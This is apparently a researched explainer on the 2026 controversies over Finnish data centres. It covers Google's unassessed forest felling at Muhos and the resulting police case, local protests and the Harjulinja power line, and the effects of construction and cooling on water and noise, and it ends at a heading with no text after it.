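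A week later the police opened a full criminal investigation into suspected impairment of the environment (*ympäristön turmeleminen*) during the preparatory work at Tuike's site. They do not appear to have named any individuals or companies as suspects, and they did not say that Kajaani was part of the investigation.

Their initial findings were about "ambiguities and deficiencies in drainage", in the translation used in *Finnish police investigate Google Finland data centre site at Muhos* (Stanciuc, 2026), and did not mention the missing EIA. This is consistent with the offence, which essentially covers unlawful acts, committed intentionally or through gross negligence, that are liable to pollute or otherwise spoil the environment. Muddy or acidic runoff fits that description more easily than felling trees too early. A court could therefore convict someone over the ditches, or acquit everyone,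 without deciding whether the felling needed an EIA first.

The offence has long carried a fine or up to two years in prison. The aggravated form carries between four months and six years, but the police did not open the case as aggravated. A company can instead face a corporate fine. The old maximum of €850,000 may still apply here, even if Finland has raised it to comply with the EU directive on environmental crime. Much of the felling took place in spring 2026, around the directive's May deadline, and Finnish courts do not apply a harsher penalty to acts committed before it took effect.

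In early December 2026 the police were still investigating the case. They expected this to take a long time and hoped to finish during 2027. In October the agency had estimated that Tuike would complete its reports for both environmental impact assessments (EIAs) by the end of the year. The agency must then hear the public and issue its conclusions before the assessments are complete.

### Did Google know that it needed an assessment?

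Bister told The Break—Down that emails and messages later showed that the company was "aware of the law" but cut the trees down anyway. The correspondence STT saw supports much of this. Tuike had started an EIA at Muhos in 2025, asked about the requirement in April 2026 and received the agency's answer in May. The felling apparently continued for about three more months.

The evidence is weaker for the felling in March and April. Tuike knew that an assessment was under way, but the agency had not yet given its view on the screening request. Ignorance still seems unlikely, since a company that was sure of its position would have had little reason to ask.

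The messages do not show that Google believed it was breaking the law. In its September reply to the agency, Tuike said it had carefully investigated the matter before starting and had found its approach completely legal. Tuike also says it received confirmation from building control in June, which could support a claim of good faith. But a month earlier, the agency responsible for the EIA had told Tuike that the normal procedure applied, and a local official's receipt for a notice could not change that.

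Some reports also made the April request sound worse than it was. Peltonen (2026), in *HS*, wrote in her headline that Google had tried to get an exemption for the felling, and STT used the same word in November. On 25 November, in Kaleva's *Oikaisu* (2026), STT corrected its story to say that Tuike had asked for a case-by-case decision. Tuike had therefore asked whether the rule applied to it, while a request for an exemption would have accepted that it did. The correction helps Google on that point, but it does not explain why the felling continued after the answer arrived.

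### 250,000 trees or 400,000?

The area figures are fairly consistent. Google's figures of 330 hectares and just under 200 add up to slightly less than the "more than 530" in All Things Nordic's *Google's Finnish Data-centre Expansion Has Become an Environmental Test Case* (2026). Rounding could explain the gap. Kaleva's "more than 300 hectares" refers to Muhos alone.

The tree counts look much further apart. The lower one comes from the Guardian, which e-press.gr's *Φινλανδία* (2026) summarised for Greek readers.

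| Number of trees | Who gave it | Sites it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| about 250,000 | the Guardian, as relayed by e-press.gr | one site, almost certainly Muhos |
| as many as 400,000 | The Break—Down's introduction | Muhos and Otanmäki |
| over 400,000 | Sakari Bister | Muhos, as he phrased it |

The Greek article gives the area as 816 *stremmata* (about 82 hectares). This is probably a mistranslation of 816 acres, or 330 hectares, which is the area Google confirmed for Muhos.

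The tree figures mostly agree once each is matched to the right area. A total of 250,000 trees on 330 hectares is about 760 per hectare, and 400,000 on 530 hectares is about 755. These densities are so close that the totals probably share a source, or someone multiplied an assumed density by the area. Neither total looks like a count. If Bister meant Muhos alone, his figure would mean more than 1,200 trees per hectare, which is possible in a young forest, but he more likely meant the total for both sites.

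Hectares are a better measure than the number of trees. Google has confirmed the areas, while the number of trees depends heavily on the minimum stem size counted.

### How much damage did the felling do?

The two sites cover 530 hectares, which is small by the standards of Finnish forestry. Forest owners clear-cut well over 100,000 hectares a year, so the sites together come to less than half a per cent of one year's felling. That comparison helps in judging the effect on Finland's forests as a whole, but it understates what Google did. An ordinary clear-cut usually covers a few hectares and new trees follow, while Google cleared hundreds of hectares in one place and intended the change to be permanent.

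The Greek summary of the Guardian's report also says that the clearing drove packs of wolves from their home and made them look for food nearby. The felling alone is unlikely to have done this, because a wolf pack's territory in Finland usually covers many hundreds of square kilometres and the clearing at Muhos covers 3.3. Months of machinery and traffic could well have made wolves avoid the area, but it would take tracking data to show that they moved because of it.

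Damage to smaller and less mobile species is more plausible and harder to measure now. The finished EIAs should describe the habitats on both sites, but for the felled parts they will have to rely on whatever surveys Tuike's consultants did before the felling. The agency has also reported that the company's own water monitoring at Muhos shows early signs of acidification.

### Google's explanation and apology

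Google rejected the accusation of illegality on 17 September but had apologised by 15 October, according to All Things Nordic. It does not seem to have withdrawn its legal argument, so the apology is better read as regret over how it carried out the work than as an admission of a crime.

There is also little sign of a specific remedy. Google promised on 9 September to restore forests and wetlands near its sites, but that was just after the felling had ended and before the accusations. Controlling the water at Muhos only limits further harm, and the agency was demanding better plans for that anyway.

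Another report damaged Google's claim that it had followed the proper local procedure. Helsingin Sanomat wrote that the company's representatives had put pressure on Eero Airaksinen, the building inspector in Muhos. He says he has not made a single permit decision about the site (Leinonen, *HS*, 10 October 2026). Tuike says building control told it that work could start. Both accounts can be true, because building control can acknowledge a notice without granting a permit. If so, no local official ever made a formal permit decision on the felling, and the rule against granting permits before the EIA is complete did not apply.

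### Muhos and Kajaani still want the data centres

The municipalities are in an awkward position because they stand to gain from the projects they have to supervise. Myllyoja pointed out in September that a municipality has its own responsibility to check that such projects are lawful, according to Demokraatti's *Viranomaiset kiinnostuivat Googlen keskustyömaiden hakkuista* (2026). Muhos has been open to criticism on this. The STT story that later needed correcting also reported in its headline that the municipality had known in August that the site had stormwater problems. That was two months before the state agency told Tuike to stop.

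Local leaders criticised Google for moving too fast but did not turn against the project. Two leading politicians in Muhos, Tapani Ervasti and Jarmo Markkanen, judged in October that residents had not turned against it either, according to *Muhoksen päättäjiltä ei heru Googlelle tyylipisteitä, mutta kunta haluaa yhä datakeskuksen* (Kallio, 2026). Both men speak for a municipality that wants the investment, and their judgement is weaker evidence of local opinion than a poll would be. At least one objector asked a court to stop the work.

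There is better evidence that local businesses were hopeful, at least before the scandal. Vainio and Uusitalo (2026) reported in *Rakennusteollisuuden yritykset varaavat jo tontteja Muhokselta* that construction companies were reserving plots in Muhos within days of Google's announcement, and that Kajaani was expecting hundreds of jobs in the early phase. Koskela and Virtanen (2026) reported in *Googlen jätti-investointi näkyy jo Muhoksella* that by 18 September buyers had taken the industrial and commercial plots in Muhos, and no plots for terraced houses were left.

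The stoppage hurts these people, and they may blame Google for it as much as the protesters do. *Ministeri HS:lle* (Leinonen, 2026) reports that the environment minister, Sari Multala, had warned the day before the agency's request that the felling could slow the project. Three weeks later, Järvinen gave an assurance in Oulu that Google was serious about Muhos, which suggests that some people there had begun to wonder whether it was.

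## Which other data-centre projects have drawn protests?

Google's site at Muhos is the only project that news reports clearly tie to the protests of 7 November. Residents of Ii, north of Oulu, were already objecting to a data centre in July, and the August protests took place in south-eastern Finland, hundreds of kilometres from Muhos. At least one municipality, Pyhäjoki, has rejected a project, though it isn't clear that residents' objections were the reason.

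| Link to the protests | Projects |
| --- | --- |
| Protesters singled it out on 7 November | Google in Muhos |
| Activists announced protests nearby in August | Data centres or building sites in Kouvola, Mikkeli, Lahti and Lappeenranta |
| Residents or politicians objected at another time | Ii, Pyhäjoki, and Herttoniemi in Helsinki |
| Local support, with reservations | Google in Vaala, Microsoft in Vaasa |
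| No known organised opposition | DayOne in Nurmijärvi, Pure DC in Seinäjoki |

### The August protests and the Harjulinja power line

The August protests were as much about a power line as about data centres. Activists from the Ei Harjulinjaa ("No to Harjulinja") campaign said that data centres, the quarries they need and giant transmission lines destroy nature and raise electricity prices. *Datakeskuksia vastaan osoitetaan mieltä Harjulinjan reitillä* (Liesmäki, 2026) listed the planned protests the day before they began. On Saturday 29 August, people were to gather in Kouvola, at the town hall and in the villages of Koria and Ummeljoki, and at a data-centre building site in Mikkeli. Protests in Lahti and Lappeenranta were to follow on Monday 31 August.

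Pekka Väisänen, who chairs the association Järvi-Suomen puolesta, did not sound sure that anyone would come. He described the activists as the first to swim against the current in an otherwise completely unanimous country. Less than three weeks later, 50,000 people had signed the citizens' initiative, which showed that he was wrong about the unanimity.

Harjulinja is a transmission line that Fingrid wants to build from Pyhäjärvi, south of Oulu, to the Koria substation in Kouvola. Most of it would consist of two 400-kilovolt lines side by side. The northern section, as far as Kangasniemi, would be 181 to 196 km long, according to Fingrid's environmental impact assessment programme, *Harjulinja 2 x 400+110 kilovoltin voimajohtohanke* (2025). The southern section would add 320 to 330 km. Of the four towns where protests took place in August, only Kouvola is among the municipalities the line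 would cross, although Liesmäki's headline described the protests as "on the route".

The line would usually need a strip 96 metres wide where it takes a new corridor, and where it follows an existing line, the old strip would widen by about 74 metres. The northern section alone would cover 1,500 to 1,700 hectares of forest, about three times what Google's contractors felled at Muhos and Kajaani. That is only about 0.006 per cent of Finland's forests, spread over nearly 200 km. It would also affect 600 to 660 properties, whose owners would keep the land but lose the right to build on it.

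### Is the line for data centres?

Harjulinja would carry electricity from western and northern Finland, where most of the wind power is, to the south, where consumption is growing and fossil-fuel plants are closing. No data centre would have exclusive use of the line. Fingrid expects peak demand in southern Finland to double by 2035. It also wants to keep Finland a single price area, which the law requires the grid to support. If the grid could not carry enough power south, the market might have to split, and electricity would probably cost more in the south than in the north.

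Fingrid answered the activists' argument fairly directly in September. In *Harjulinjan jatkon 2 x 400+110 kV voimajohtohanke*, slides for a group that follows the project, Nuottajärvi and Saari (2026) wrote that Fingrid had been planning the line since before the data-centre boom and would need it even if nobody built data centres in Finland. They listed other reasons for the line, such as electric boilers for district heating, batteries and the end of imports from Russia. But they also wrote that data centres strengthen the case for it, and put those under construction at 5,000 MW, twice the capacity that Manner had counted in June as having an investment decision or a start date. Fingrid may be counting the full connections that developers have asked for, regardless of how much they build first.

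The timetable also weakens the link between Harjulinja and the sites where people protested. Fingrid expects to build the line between 2030 and 2032, so data centres already under construction in 2026 will probably have to manage without it for several years. The northern projects need it even less, because a data centre in Muhos would use electricity north of the bottleneck and might slightly reduce the amount that has to travel south. Opponents of both Harjulinja and Google's northern sites therefore can't easily blame one for the other, although they can object to the loss of forest from each.

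The activists have one advantage over people who oppose a single data centre, because ministers do not decide on individual data centres but will have to decide on Harjulinja. Fingrid cannot build the line without an expropriation permit from the national government, and the Energy Authority must first confirm that the line is necessary.

### DayOne's three projects

Liesmäki named the locations of the August protests but no developers. The most likely target in Lahti is DayOne, a Singapore-based company that has committed about €1.2 billion to a project there. DayOne also has a joint venture with a local partner in Kouvola, but many companies, including TikTok, are interested in Kouvola, so the protest there could have been about any of them or about the line itself.

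DayOne's biggest Finnish plan is in Nurmijärvi, 25 km from Helsinki. In a January press release, DayOne (2026) said the project could reach 560 MW, the same as the largest project on Manner's list. The municipality had begun handling a preliminary land sale but had not finished the zoning. The project also needs a permit from the Ministry of Defence. DayOne forecast up to 1,000 construction workers at the peak and eventually up to 700 permanent jobs, and said it was preparing to support local education, environmental protection and culture.

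The full 560 MW will not be available for several years. *Data centre site*, the energy company Fortum's description of the plot, lists about 110 MW of grid capacity from the end of 2025 and more than 500 MW from around 2030.

Nurmijärvi and Seinäjoki do not seem to have had protests of their own, though people may have protested in one of the smaller towns that Bloomberg did not name on 7 November. Power Technology's *Pure DC plans $1.72bn AI data centre campus in Finland* (2026) reported plans for well over 550 MW in Seinäjoki. If protesters cared most about size, these two sites would be obvious targets.

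### Ii, Pyhäjoki and Vaala

In Ii, residents of Kärppäsuontie oppose a data centre in Herva because traffic on the road could grow from 30 vehicles a day to 1,700, Kari (2026) reported in *Iin datakeskushanke herättää pelkoa hankealueella*. The headline quoted someone as saying that their dreams in life had "crumbled completely".

This was in mid-July, two months before the felling at Muhos became national news. The objection is also quite different from those at Google's sites. Lorries and commuters would spoil a quiet road even if the developer obeyed the law and felled no protected forest. A national cap or heavier sanctions would not help the road's residents, who need a different access road or a different site. The municipality can require either through zoning.

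In Pyhäjoki, on the coast south-west of Oulu, the municipal board rejected a data centre planned by the company Enetron Park at the first step, voting 5–2 on 28 September against starting the zoning, according to Myllykoski (2026), in *Pyhäjoki torppasi Enetron Parkin datakeskuksen*. Eija Flink of the Left Alliance proposed the rejection and Kaisa Salmivuori-Väänänen of the National Coalition seconded it, so support for the rejection came from both left and right.

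Jarmo Keto of Enetron Park said the company was surprised and disappointed, and would study the decision and talk to the municipality. He thought the data centre would very probably not come to Pyhäjoki. The municipal manager, Matti Soronen, also expected the matter to end there.

The vote came eleven days after the Muhos story broke. The story may have made board members more cautious, but the timing alone is weak evidence. The project was also the third data-centre project in Pyhäjoki, so rejecting it does not necessarily mean the board opposed the industry. The case does show how easily a municipality can stop a project by refusing to zone for it.

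Google had planned to start felling 170 hectares of forest in autumn 2026 in Vaala, a municipality between Muhos and Kajaani, but it postponed the work by a year after the Muhos case. The municipality said it would not have allowed the felling anyway, though it said so only after Google's postponement, according to Pekki (2026), in *Muhoksen tapauksen jälkeen Google siirsi Vaalan hakkuita vuodella*. The municipality's permission may matter more in Vaala than it did in Muhos, because 170 hectares is below the EIA Act's 200-hectare threshold.

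Google postponed the felling more because of the scandal in neighbouring Muhos than because of opposition in Vaala. Two weeks earlier, Kaleva had asked Vaala residents about the project, and Pekki (2026), in *Vaalalaisten usko Googlen datakeskukseen ei kaadu Muhoksen synkkiin uutisiin*, found that they still believed in it, though one said that Vaala should not make the same mistakes. The newspaper's questions were not a poll. Google has not said that it will spare the forest.

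### Projects that surprised the people who live there

Another complaint is a lack of information. For *Näin Vaasan valtuutetut ajattelevat Microsoftin datakeskuksesta*, Kuikka (2026) emailed every city councillor in Vaasa to ask whether they supported Microsoft's data centre and wanted the council to deal with it. Support was overwhelming, but many councillors complained that they had too little information. Lapin Kansa filed *Avoin kirje Tervolan päättäjille* (2026), a September open letter to the decision-makers of Tervola in southern Lapland, under both "data centres" and "openness".

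On 26 November, almost three weeks after the march, Yle reported that an Austrian company, Onzero, wanted to open a 120 MW data centre in Helsinki's Herttoniemi district as early as 2027, at a cost of €4 billion. Residents had not heard of the plan, and Cedar News' *Neljän miljardin datakeskushanke löi Helsingin päättäjät ällikällä* (2026), which relayed Yle's follow-up the next day, reported that the city's politicians, including the mayors, had not either. A government minister asked how that was possible, according to the headline of Cedar News' *Datakeskus yllätti Helsingin johdon* (2026), a summary of a story in the tabloid Iltalehti.

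The permit system may explain how elected politicians could learn about a €4 billion project from the news without any official having broken a rule. The site is in an existing industrial area. If the land is private and already zoned for this kind of building, the first public step may be an application for a building permit. Residents would then have much less influence than in Pyhäjoki, where the developer needed a new plan.

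Onzero's plan to open a 120 MW centre in 2027 seems unrealistic unless the company has already secured a grid connection, because new connections around Helsinki are limited. The price also looks high, at about €33 million per megawatt, compared with less than €14 million for the first phase of Pure DC's campus in Seinäjoki. Onzero's figure probably includes the servers, which can easily cost more than the building.

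The Herttoniemi plan was not yet public on 7 November, so nobody could have named it then, but it supports the marchers' complaint about coordination. If the mayors of the capital don't know about a project of this size in their own city, it is hard to believe that anyone is keeping track of projects across the whole country.

### City sites and forest sites

Onzero's strongest argument for the centre is its waste heat, which could supply nearly a tenth of Helsinki's district heating, according to The New Finland's *Massive €4 billion AI data centre planned for Helsinki’s Herttoniemi district* (2026). This is plausible, since servers drawing 120 MW all year would give off about 1 TWh of heat and the city uses somewhere around 6 TWh. Much of the summer heat would go to waste, though, because few people need it then. Helsinki has been inviting such projects for their heat. *Cost-effective and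 emissions-cutting Data Centres in Helsinki*, a page on the city's marketing site, MyHelsinki, offers operators the chance to sell their waste heat to the city's network.

Microsoft's data centres west of Helsinki are further along. *The Hepokorpi Project* (City of Espoo, 2026) describes the heat-recovery scheme there as one of the largest of its kind in the world. According to Kirkkonummen Sanomat, Microsoft and Fortum announced the scheme in spring 2022 and plan to start recovering heat in 2027. Even here, in the most favourable part of the country, only two of the three campuses Microsoft is building, those in Espoo and Kirkkonummi, will supply heat.

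A large data centre in a northern forest has far fewer customers for its heat. Vaala, for example, has only a few thousand inhabitants, so most of the heat from a large centre there would have to be released into the air or water. The forest sites therefore provide fewer local benefits, apart from jobs and tax income, while taking up more natural land.

Waste heat does not seem to decide whether people accept a project, though. Lahti and Kouvola have district heating, and activists still chose them for the August protests. The best evidence on what matters comes from Jukka Saksi, a communications adviser who interviewed 40 municipal leaders in autumn 2026. They told him that residents judge projects mainly by their effects on nature and jobs, and also worry about the price of electricity and who owns the data centre, according to Lampinen (2026) in *Datakeskushankkeen kritiikki osuu kunnan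 johtoon*. Waste heat was not among the main concerns.

Reactions were calmest where the developer had chosen a ready industrial plot or an old factory with no close neighbours, and most critical where a project would be built next to homes or on natural land. The disputes in Ii and Muhos fit this pattern well. The leaders most often described local attitudes as calm or positive, and about a quarter said opinion was divided. However, they have an interest in seeing their residents as content, and Saksi himself warned that silence does not yet mean trust.

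About a quarter of the leaders also said they had come under personal pressure, even though more than half thought the grid determines whether a project goes ahead. Residents direct their anger at the municipality because it is the only party they can easily reach.

Herttoniemi is hard to classify by these standards. The site is industrial and its heat has a ready buyer, but thousands of people live in that part of the capital, and they found out about the project from the news.

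## Are the concerns about water and noise well founded?

The concern about water is well founded at Muhos, where muddy water from Google's building site has already reached the Oulujoki, the river that supplies the city of Oulu. This was caused by construction, whereas most foreign stories are about the water used to cool servers. Noise is a realistic worry for homes within a few hundred metres of a large centre, but published measurements or complaints from centres already running in Finland are hard to find.

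The main demands in Helsinki on 7 November did not concern water or noise. Bister told The Break—Down that Finns had followed stories about both in American media. People living along the Oulujoki also had their own complaint.

### Mud in the Oulujoki

Antti Jakonen, who had been watching the runoff from Google's site, called it "muddy water from a shit ditch". Helaakoski (2026) quoted him on 13 October in *"Kuravettä paskaojasta", kuvailee Googlen työmaan valumavesiä tarkkaillut Antti Jakonen* and added that clay was still washing into Oulu's water supply.

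Roots and ground vegetation hold soil in place and slow the runoff from rain. Once contractors have felled the trees, stripped the topsoil and dug ditches, rain carries loose soil into the streams, where it clouds the water and settles on the gravel that fish spawn in. Nitrogen and phosphorus wash out too, because no trees are left to take them up and drained peat begins to decay. Blasting can add more nitrogen. Lupa- ja valvontavirasto, the Finnish Supervisory Agency, said in an opinion on another project, near the river Kiiminkijoki, that most construction effects on water are brief. The exceptions are peat and acid sulphate soils, where building and drainage can pollute the water for a long time.

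Stormwater problems at the Muhos site began well before the public heard of them. On 12 August, after heavy rain, the municipal manager, Kimmo Hinno, emailed a colleague that Google's people were "a bit in trouble" with stormwater, according to Demokraatti's *STT* (2026). He supposed it was the municipality's job to drain the water safely from the area. That month, the Finnish Supervisory Agency also received a report that water full of solids was running from the site into the Oulujoki.

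The agency told Google's subsidiary, Tuike, to submit its ditching plans and explain how it would manage the water. Tuike then got extra time, Rahko (2026) reported on 5 November in *Google sai lisäaikaa Muhoksen vesienhallintaselvityksen toimittamiseen*. On 24 November the agency accepted that the planned measures were specific enough to prevent pollution and allowed the necessary work to go ahead, according to Demokraatti's *LVV* (2026). By then, about three months after the first report, autumn rain had made the site muddier.

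Stopping construction did not stop the runoff, because bare ground keeps losing soil after work ends. The agency's October request had even covered ditching, which contributes to the runoff but is also part of the remedy. The freeze that the protesters want would also leave runoff continuing at any site that contractors have already cleared, so it would need an exception for drainage and replanting.

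The director of Oulu's water utility, Oulun Vesi, said there was certainly nothing wrong with the drinking water (Lilja, 2026, *"Juomavedessä ei todellakaan ole vikaa", puhahtaa Oulun Veden johtaja*). Jakonen could still be right about the river, since the utility treats the water before anyone drinks it. Anne Tolvanen of the Natural Resources Institute told Lilja that the effects were local but that Google had to fix them immediately, and she wanted dams on the site. Local effects can still include serious damage to the small streams between the site and the river, which have far less water to dilute the mud.

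### Acid from the ground

Some soils and rocks contain sulphides, sulphur compounds that do little harm while they stay waterlogged. When contractors drain the ground or dig it up, oxygen reaches the sulphides and turns them into sulphuric acid. The acid dissolves metals such as aluminium and nickel, and the mixture can kill fish. This can go on for years. It is one reason why runoff can do more harm than the muddying reported in the headline of Aitoaho (2026), *Datakeskuksen työmaa samensi Muhoksen vedet* ("Data centre construction site muddied Muhos's waters"). Aitoaho interviewed a professor of water engineering at the University of Oulu about how to identify runoff risks before felling starts.

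Experts had identified the acid risk at Muhos more than three months before the felling began. The site is close to an area of acid sulphate soils, and the Geological Survey of Finland found signs of black shale, a sulphur-rich rock, in the middle of the site. The Survey advised Google to map the shale before digging or quarrying, and the Oulu region's environmental authority went further, calling studies of the shale essential. Both comments are in Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus' *Yhteysviranomaisen lausunto ympäristövaikutusten arviointiohjelmasta* (2025), the opinion on Google's EIA programme that the regional authority issued on 28 November 2025.

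The early signs of acidification in Tuike's own monitoring don't prove that the shale is responsible, because water draining from peat is naturally acidic. A finished EIA should have answered that question before anyone dug, and would have given a better record of the streams' earlier condition.

### How much water would cooling take?

Data centres can get rid of their heat in several ways, with very different effects on water.

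| Cooling method | How the heat leaves | Main effect on water | Finnish example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooling towers | Some of the water evaporates and takes the heat with it | Constant need for fresh water, and treated water to discharge | One of Google's two options at Muhos |
| Closed loop with chillers | The same liquid circulates, and chillers and fans pass its heat to the air | Very little, unless coolant leaks | Planned chillers at Koria in Kouvola |
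| Outside air | Fans blow air through the server halls | Very little | Assumed in the noise study for Lakari in Rauma |
| Seawater | Seawater takes up heat in a heat exchanger and flows back warmer | Local warming of the sea | Google's existing centre in Hamina |

When water evaporates in a cooling tower, its salts stay behind, so the operator has to regularly drain some of the water and replace it. Operators also usually add chemicals to prevent limescale, corrosion and bacterial growth, and some of the chemicals leave with the drained water. An environmental permit can limit the chemicals in the discharge and its temperature.

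When the regional authority commented on Google's planned data centre in Muhos, the company had not chosen between cooling towers and air cooling with chillers. With towers, the centre would take about 20 million cubic metres of water a year from the Oulujoki, according to the regional council's comments in Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus' opinion. That is as much as roughly 450,000 people use at home, at 120 litres a day each, but it is only about 0.6 cubic metres a second, compared with the river's average flow of around 250.

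The river's flow is the better comparison here, because Google's water use would not leave any household without water. The coalition Stop Dirty Data Centres warns that data centres deprive people and nature of fresh water when they need it most. That may be true in dry parts of southern Europe, but it would be a weak argument against one centre on one of Finland's largest rivers.

The concern about water is stronger when several centres draw from the river in a dry summer. Fortum, which produces hydropower on the Oulujoki, asked for a study of the combined effect of all planned withdrawals, including on the level of Lake Oulujärvi upstream. Google also plans to build at Vaala, on the same river. Fortum would prefer air cooling alone, which it considers best for the environment. It also has a commercial interest in this position, since water that evaporates at Muhos can't generate power downstream.

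Most of the water would probably return to the river. Evaporating all 20 million cubic metres in a year would take the heat from about 1,500 MW of servers running constantly, nearly three times the size of the largest Finnish project that Manner listed in June. Google hasn't announced the size of Muhos, but it is unlikely to be that large.

The water would return to the river warmer, but even if all of it came back 10 degrees warmer, it would heat the whole river by less than 0.03 degrees at average flow. The effect would be much stronger near the outlet and when the flow is low. Fortum is worried about the winter ice and about a fish farm at Montta, which raises salmon and sea trout for restocking and already has trouble keeping fish alive in warm water. The fisheries authority did not expect the centre to take in water at a considerable rate, but it objected that Google's programme had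 no explanation of how the project could affect fish and no plans for new fish surveys.

Water is a much smaller issue for a centre on an industrial plot. In Järvenpää, north of Helsinki, a developer plans a centre with 100 to 130 MW of computing equipment on 8.8 hectares. Its consultants left surface water and groundwater out of the full assessment because they expected little or no effect, according to *Järvenpään datakeskus* (Grönvall, Hirvonen and colleagues, 2026). The developer pays the consultants, so they have some reason to be optimistic, but their case is fairly good because the site is small, lies in an industrial area and has no forest or peatland to drain on the scale of Muhos.

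### Diesel and other leaks

Every large centre also keeps diesel for its backup generators. The Järvenpää generators would have a combined fuel input of up to about 455 MW. Running them all at full power for a day would burn around 1,100 cubic metres of diesel, so a site prepared for long power cuts has to store a lot. A major spill could spoil groundwater for decades, but one is unlikely if the tanks have double walls and leak alarms, which a permit can require.

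Small spills from construction machinery are more likely. In July 2026 the City of Oulu, whose environmental office also covers Muhos, approved rock blasting and crushing for a data centre in Muhos, almost certainly Google's. The decision, Oulun kaupunki's *Ympäristönsuojelulain 118 §:n mukainen tilapäistä melua ja tärinää aiheuttava toiminta* (2026), required the contractor to keep absorbent material wherever it refuelled machines or stored chemicals. Its purpose was to regulate temporary noise and vibration, so it did not deal with muddy or acidic runoff.

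### Where the noise comes from

Data centres that use less water for cooling tend to make more noise. Air carries much less heat than water, so an air-cooled centre has to move very large amounts of air. Rauman kaupunki (2026) published a noise study for a centre with 32 server halls planned in Lakari, in Rauma on the west coast. Air would enter each hall through the walls and leave through the roof, and the study treats each hall's entire roof as a noise source.

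The company Hyperco plans to install 60 chillers (large refrigeration machines with compressors and fans) and 66 backup generators at its data centre at Koria in Kouvola, according to *Kouvolan datakeskuksen meluselvitys* (Vuorela, Ahola and Nuutinen, 2026). Each chiller has a sound power of 96 decibels (dB). The decibel scale is logarithmic, so 60 identical chillers are together about 18 dB louder than one.

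The generators are quieter in their containers, at 86 dB each, and rarely run. Vuorela and colleagues assumed that the operator would test five at a time for an hour during the day. All 66 would run at once only in a power cut.

Construction is the loudest phase. At one home in Koria, the daytime average would reach 69 dB while contractors drive piles into the ground, compared with 36 dB now. This modelled average is based on only two hours of pile driving a day, so the noise during those hours would be well above 69 dB. The earthworks would last some months and the piling less than that.

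### Finland's guideline values

A government decision from 1992 sets outdoor guideline values for average noise:

| Area | Day, 7:00–22:00 | Night, 22:00–7:00 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Housing | 55 dB | 50 dB, or 45 dB in new residential areas |
| Holiday homes outside towns, campsites and nature reserves | 45 dB | 40 dB |

Planners and permit authorities use these values when they decide what a developer may build. The values become binding on an operator when an authority writes them into a permit. Because they are averages over the whole day or night, a short burst of noise can exceed the figure without breaching the guideline. If the noise is impulsive, like banging, or concentrated in a narrow frequency band, like a hum or a whine, the assessor has to add 5 dB to its level before comparing it with the guideline.

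### How far the sound carries

In open air, sound from a single point loses about 6 dB each time the distance doubles. The formula is L₂ = L₁ − 20 × log₁₀(d₂/d₁), where L is the sound level and d the distance. Suppose a centre produces 65 dB at 100 metres:

| Distance | Sound level |
| --- | --- |
| 100 m | 65 dB |
| 200 m | 59 dB |
| 400 m | 53 dB |
| 800 m | 47 dB |
| 1,000 m | 45 dB |

The level would fall to 50 dB, the night guideline for existing housing, at about 560 metres. If the sound were tonal, the extra 5 dB would increase that distance to 1,000 metres. The night guideline for holiday homes is 40 dB, so they would have to be almost 1.8 km away even without the extra 5 dB.

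Soft ground, hills and the air reduce these levels further. Wind towards the listener can raise them, and so can still, clear nights when cold air lies near the ground. The formula also treats a large centre as a single point, so close to a long row of chillers the sound falls more slowly with distance than the formula predicts.

The rule explains why construction noise should trouble few people at Muhos. The contractor gave the noise level of its machines as 100 dB and the distance to the nearest homes as about 2 km. If the 100 dB is the level one metre from the machines, the formula gives 34 dB at the homes, and Oulun kaupunki expected 30 to 35 dB. The contractor's 100 dB looks low for a rock crusher and drilling rigs, but even another 10 dB would leave the homes well below the daytime guideline. The remoteness that made Muhos a bad site for forests also makes it a fairly good one for noise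 and strengthens the case for air cooling there.

### Why a low hum can disturb people

The usual decibel figures give less weight to low-pitched sounds, because the ear is less sensitive to them. A 100-hertz hum, typical of European transformers, is recorded at about 19 dB below its physical level. Walls and closed windows also block high-pitched sounds much better than low ones, so the hum makes up a larger share of what people hear indoors. A bedroom can therefore have a modest decibel reading even when its occupant can't ignore the hum.

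The noise also continues at night, when traffic dies down and people want to sleep, because servers need cooling around the clock. On 14 November Yle interviewed a researcher who had studied EIA reports for Finnish data centres. According to Cedar News' summary of Yle's report, *Datakeskusten sirisevä melu voi tunkeutua koteihin* (2026), the researcher said that the ear does not get used to the sound, and that nobody knows what the real noise will be until the plant starts.

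Social-media posts blame data centres for infrasound, which is too low-pitched for most people to hear, but some of these claims are exaggerated. *Data Center Noise and Infrasound*, a guide from the small American town of Linn Valley for its residents, accepts some of the concerns about noise but finds that several popular claims go beyond the research.

### What the Kouvola study found

Koria is a much harder test than Muhos because people live right beside the site. Vuorela and colleagues compared today's noise, which in their model comes only from traffic, with the noise once the centre is running:

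| Average level at night | Now | Chillers at half power | Chillers at full power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A quiet home near the site (point A1) | 32 dB | 45 dB | 48 dB |
| A home less than 200 m from the chillers (point A7) | 43 dB | 48 dB | 50 dB |

All of these are within the 50 dB guideline. The study concludes that the only home above it during operation would be one beside a main road that already exceeds it. But the quiet home would become 16 dB noisier, which most people would hear as about three times as loud. Its residents could reasonably feel that the centre had ruined their evenings, even if it complied with every guideline.

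The study's assumptions are cautious. The full-power case assumes that the chillers run at full capacity all night, which would be unusual in Finland. The model also assumes weather that helps sound travel, and it leaves out any noise reduction from trees because they could be cut down.

The study seems less cautious about tonal noise. It mentions the 5 dB addition for such noise but does not appear to apply it to the chillers. With the addition, the centre's own noise at full power would exceed the night guideline at six of the nine homes in the model, reaching 55 dB at the home closest to the chillers. At half power, only the closest homes would be over the guideline, by a decibel or two. Compliance on a hot night could therefore depend on whether the chillers hum, and the manufacturer's figures in the study aren't enough to tell whether they do.

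Other Finnish assessments reach similar conclusions. Grönvall and colleagues rate the operating noise in Järvenpää as minor. *Melumallinnus*, the noise study for another Finnish EIA, found that the cooling equipment met the requirements at the nearest homes, and that generators running for 24 hours in an emergency could raise the level to 55 dB. These are all predictions, so it would help a great deal if Google and Nebius published measurements from around the large centres in Hamina and Mäntsälä, which have been running for years.

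### Do the foreign noise cases apply to Finland?

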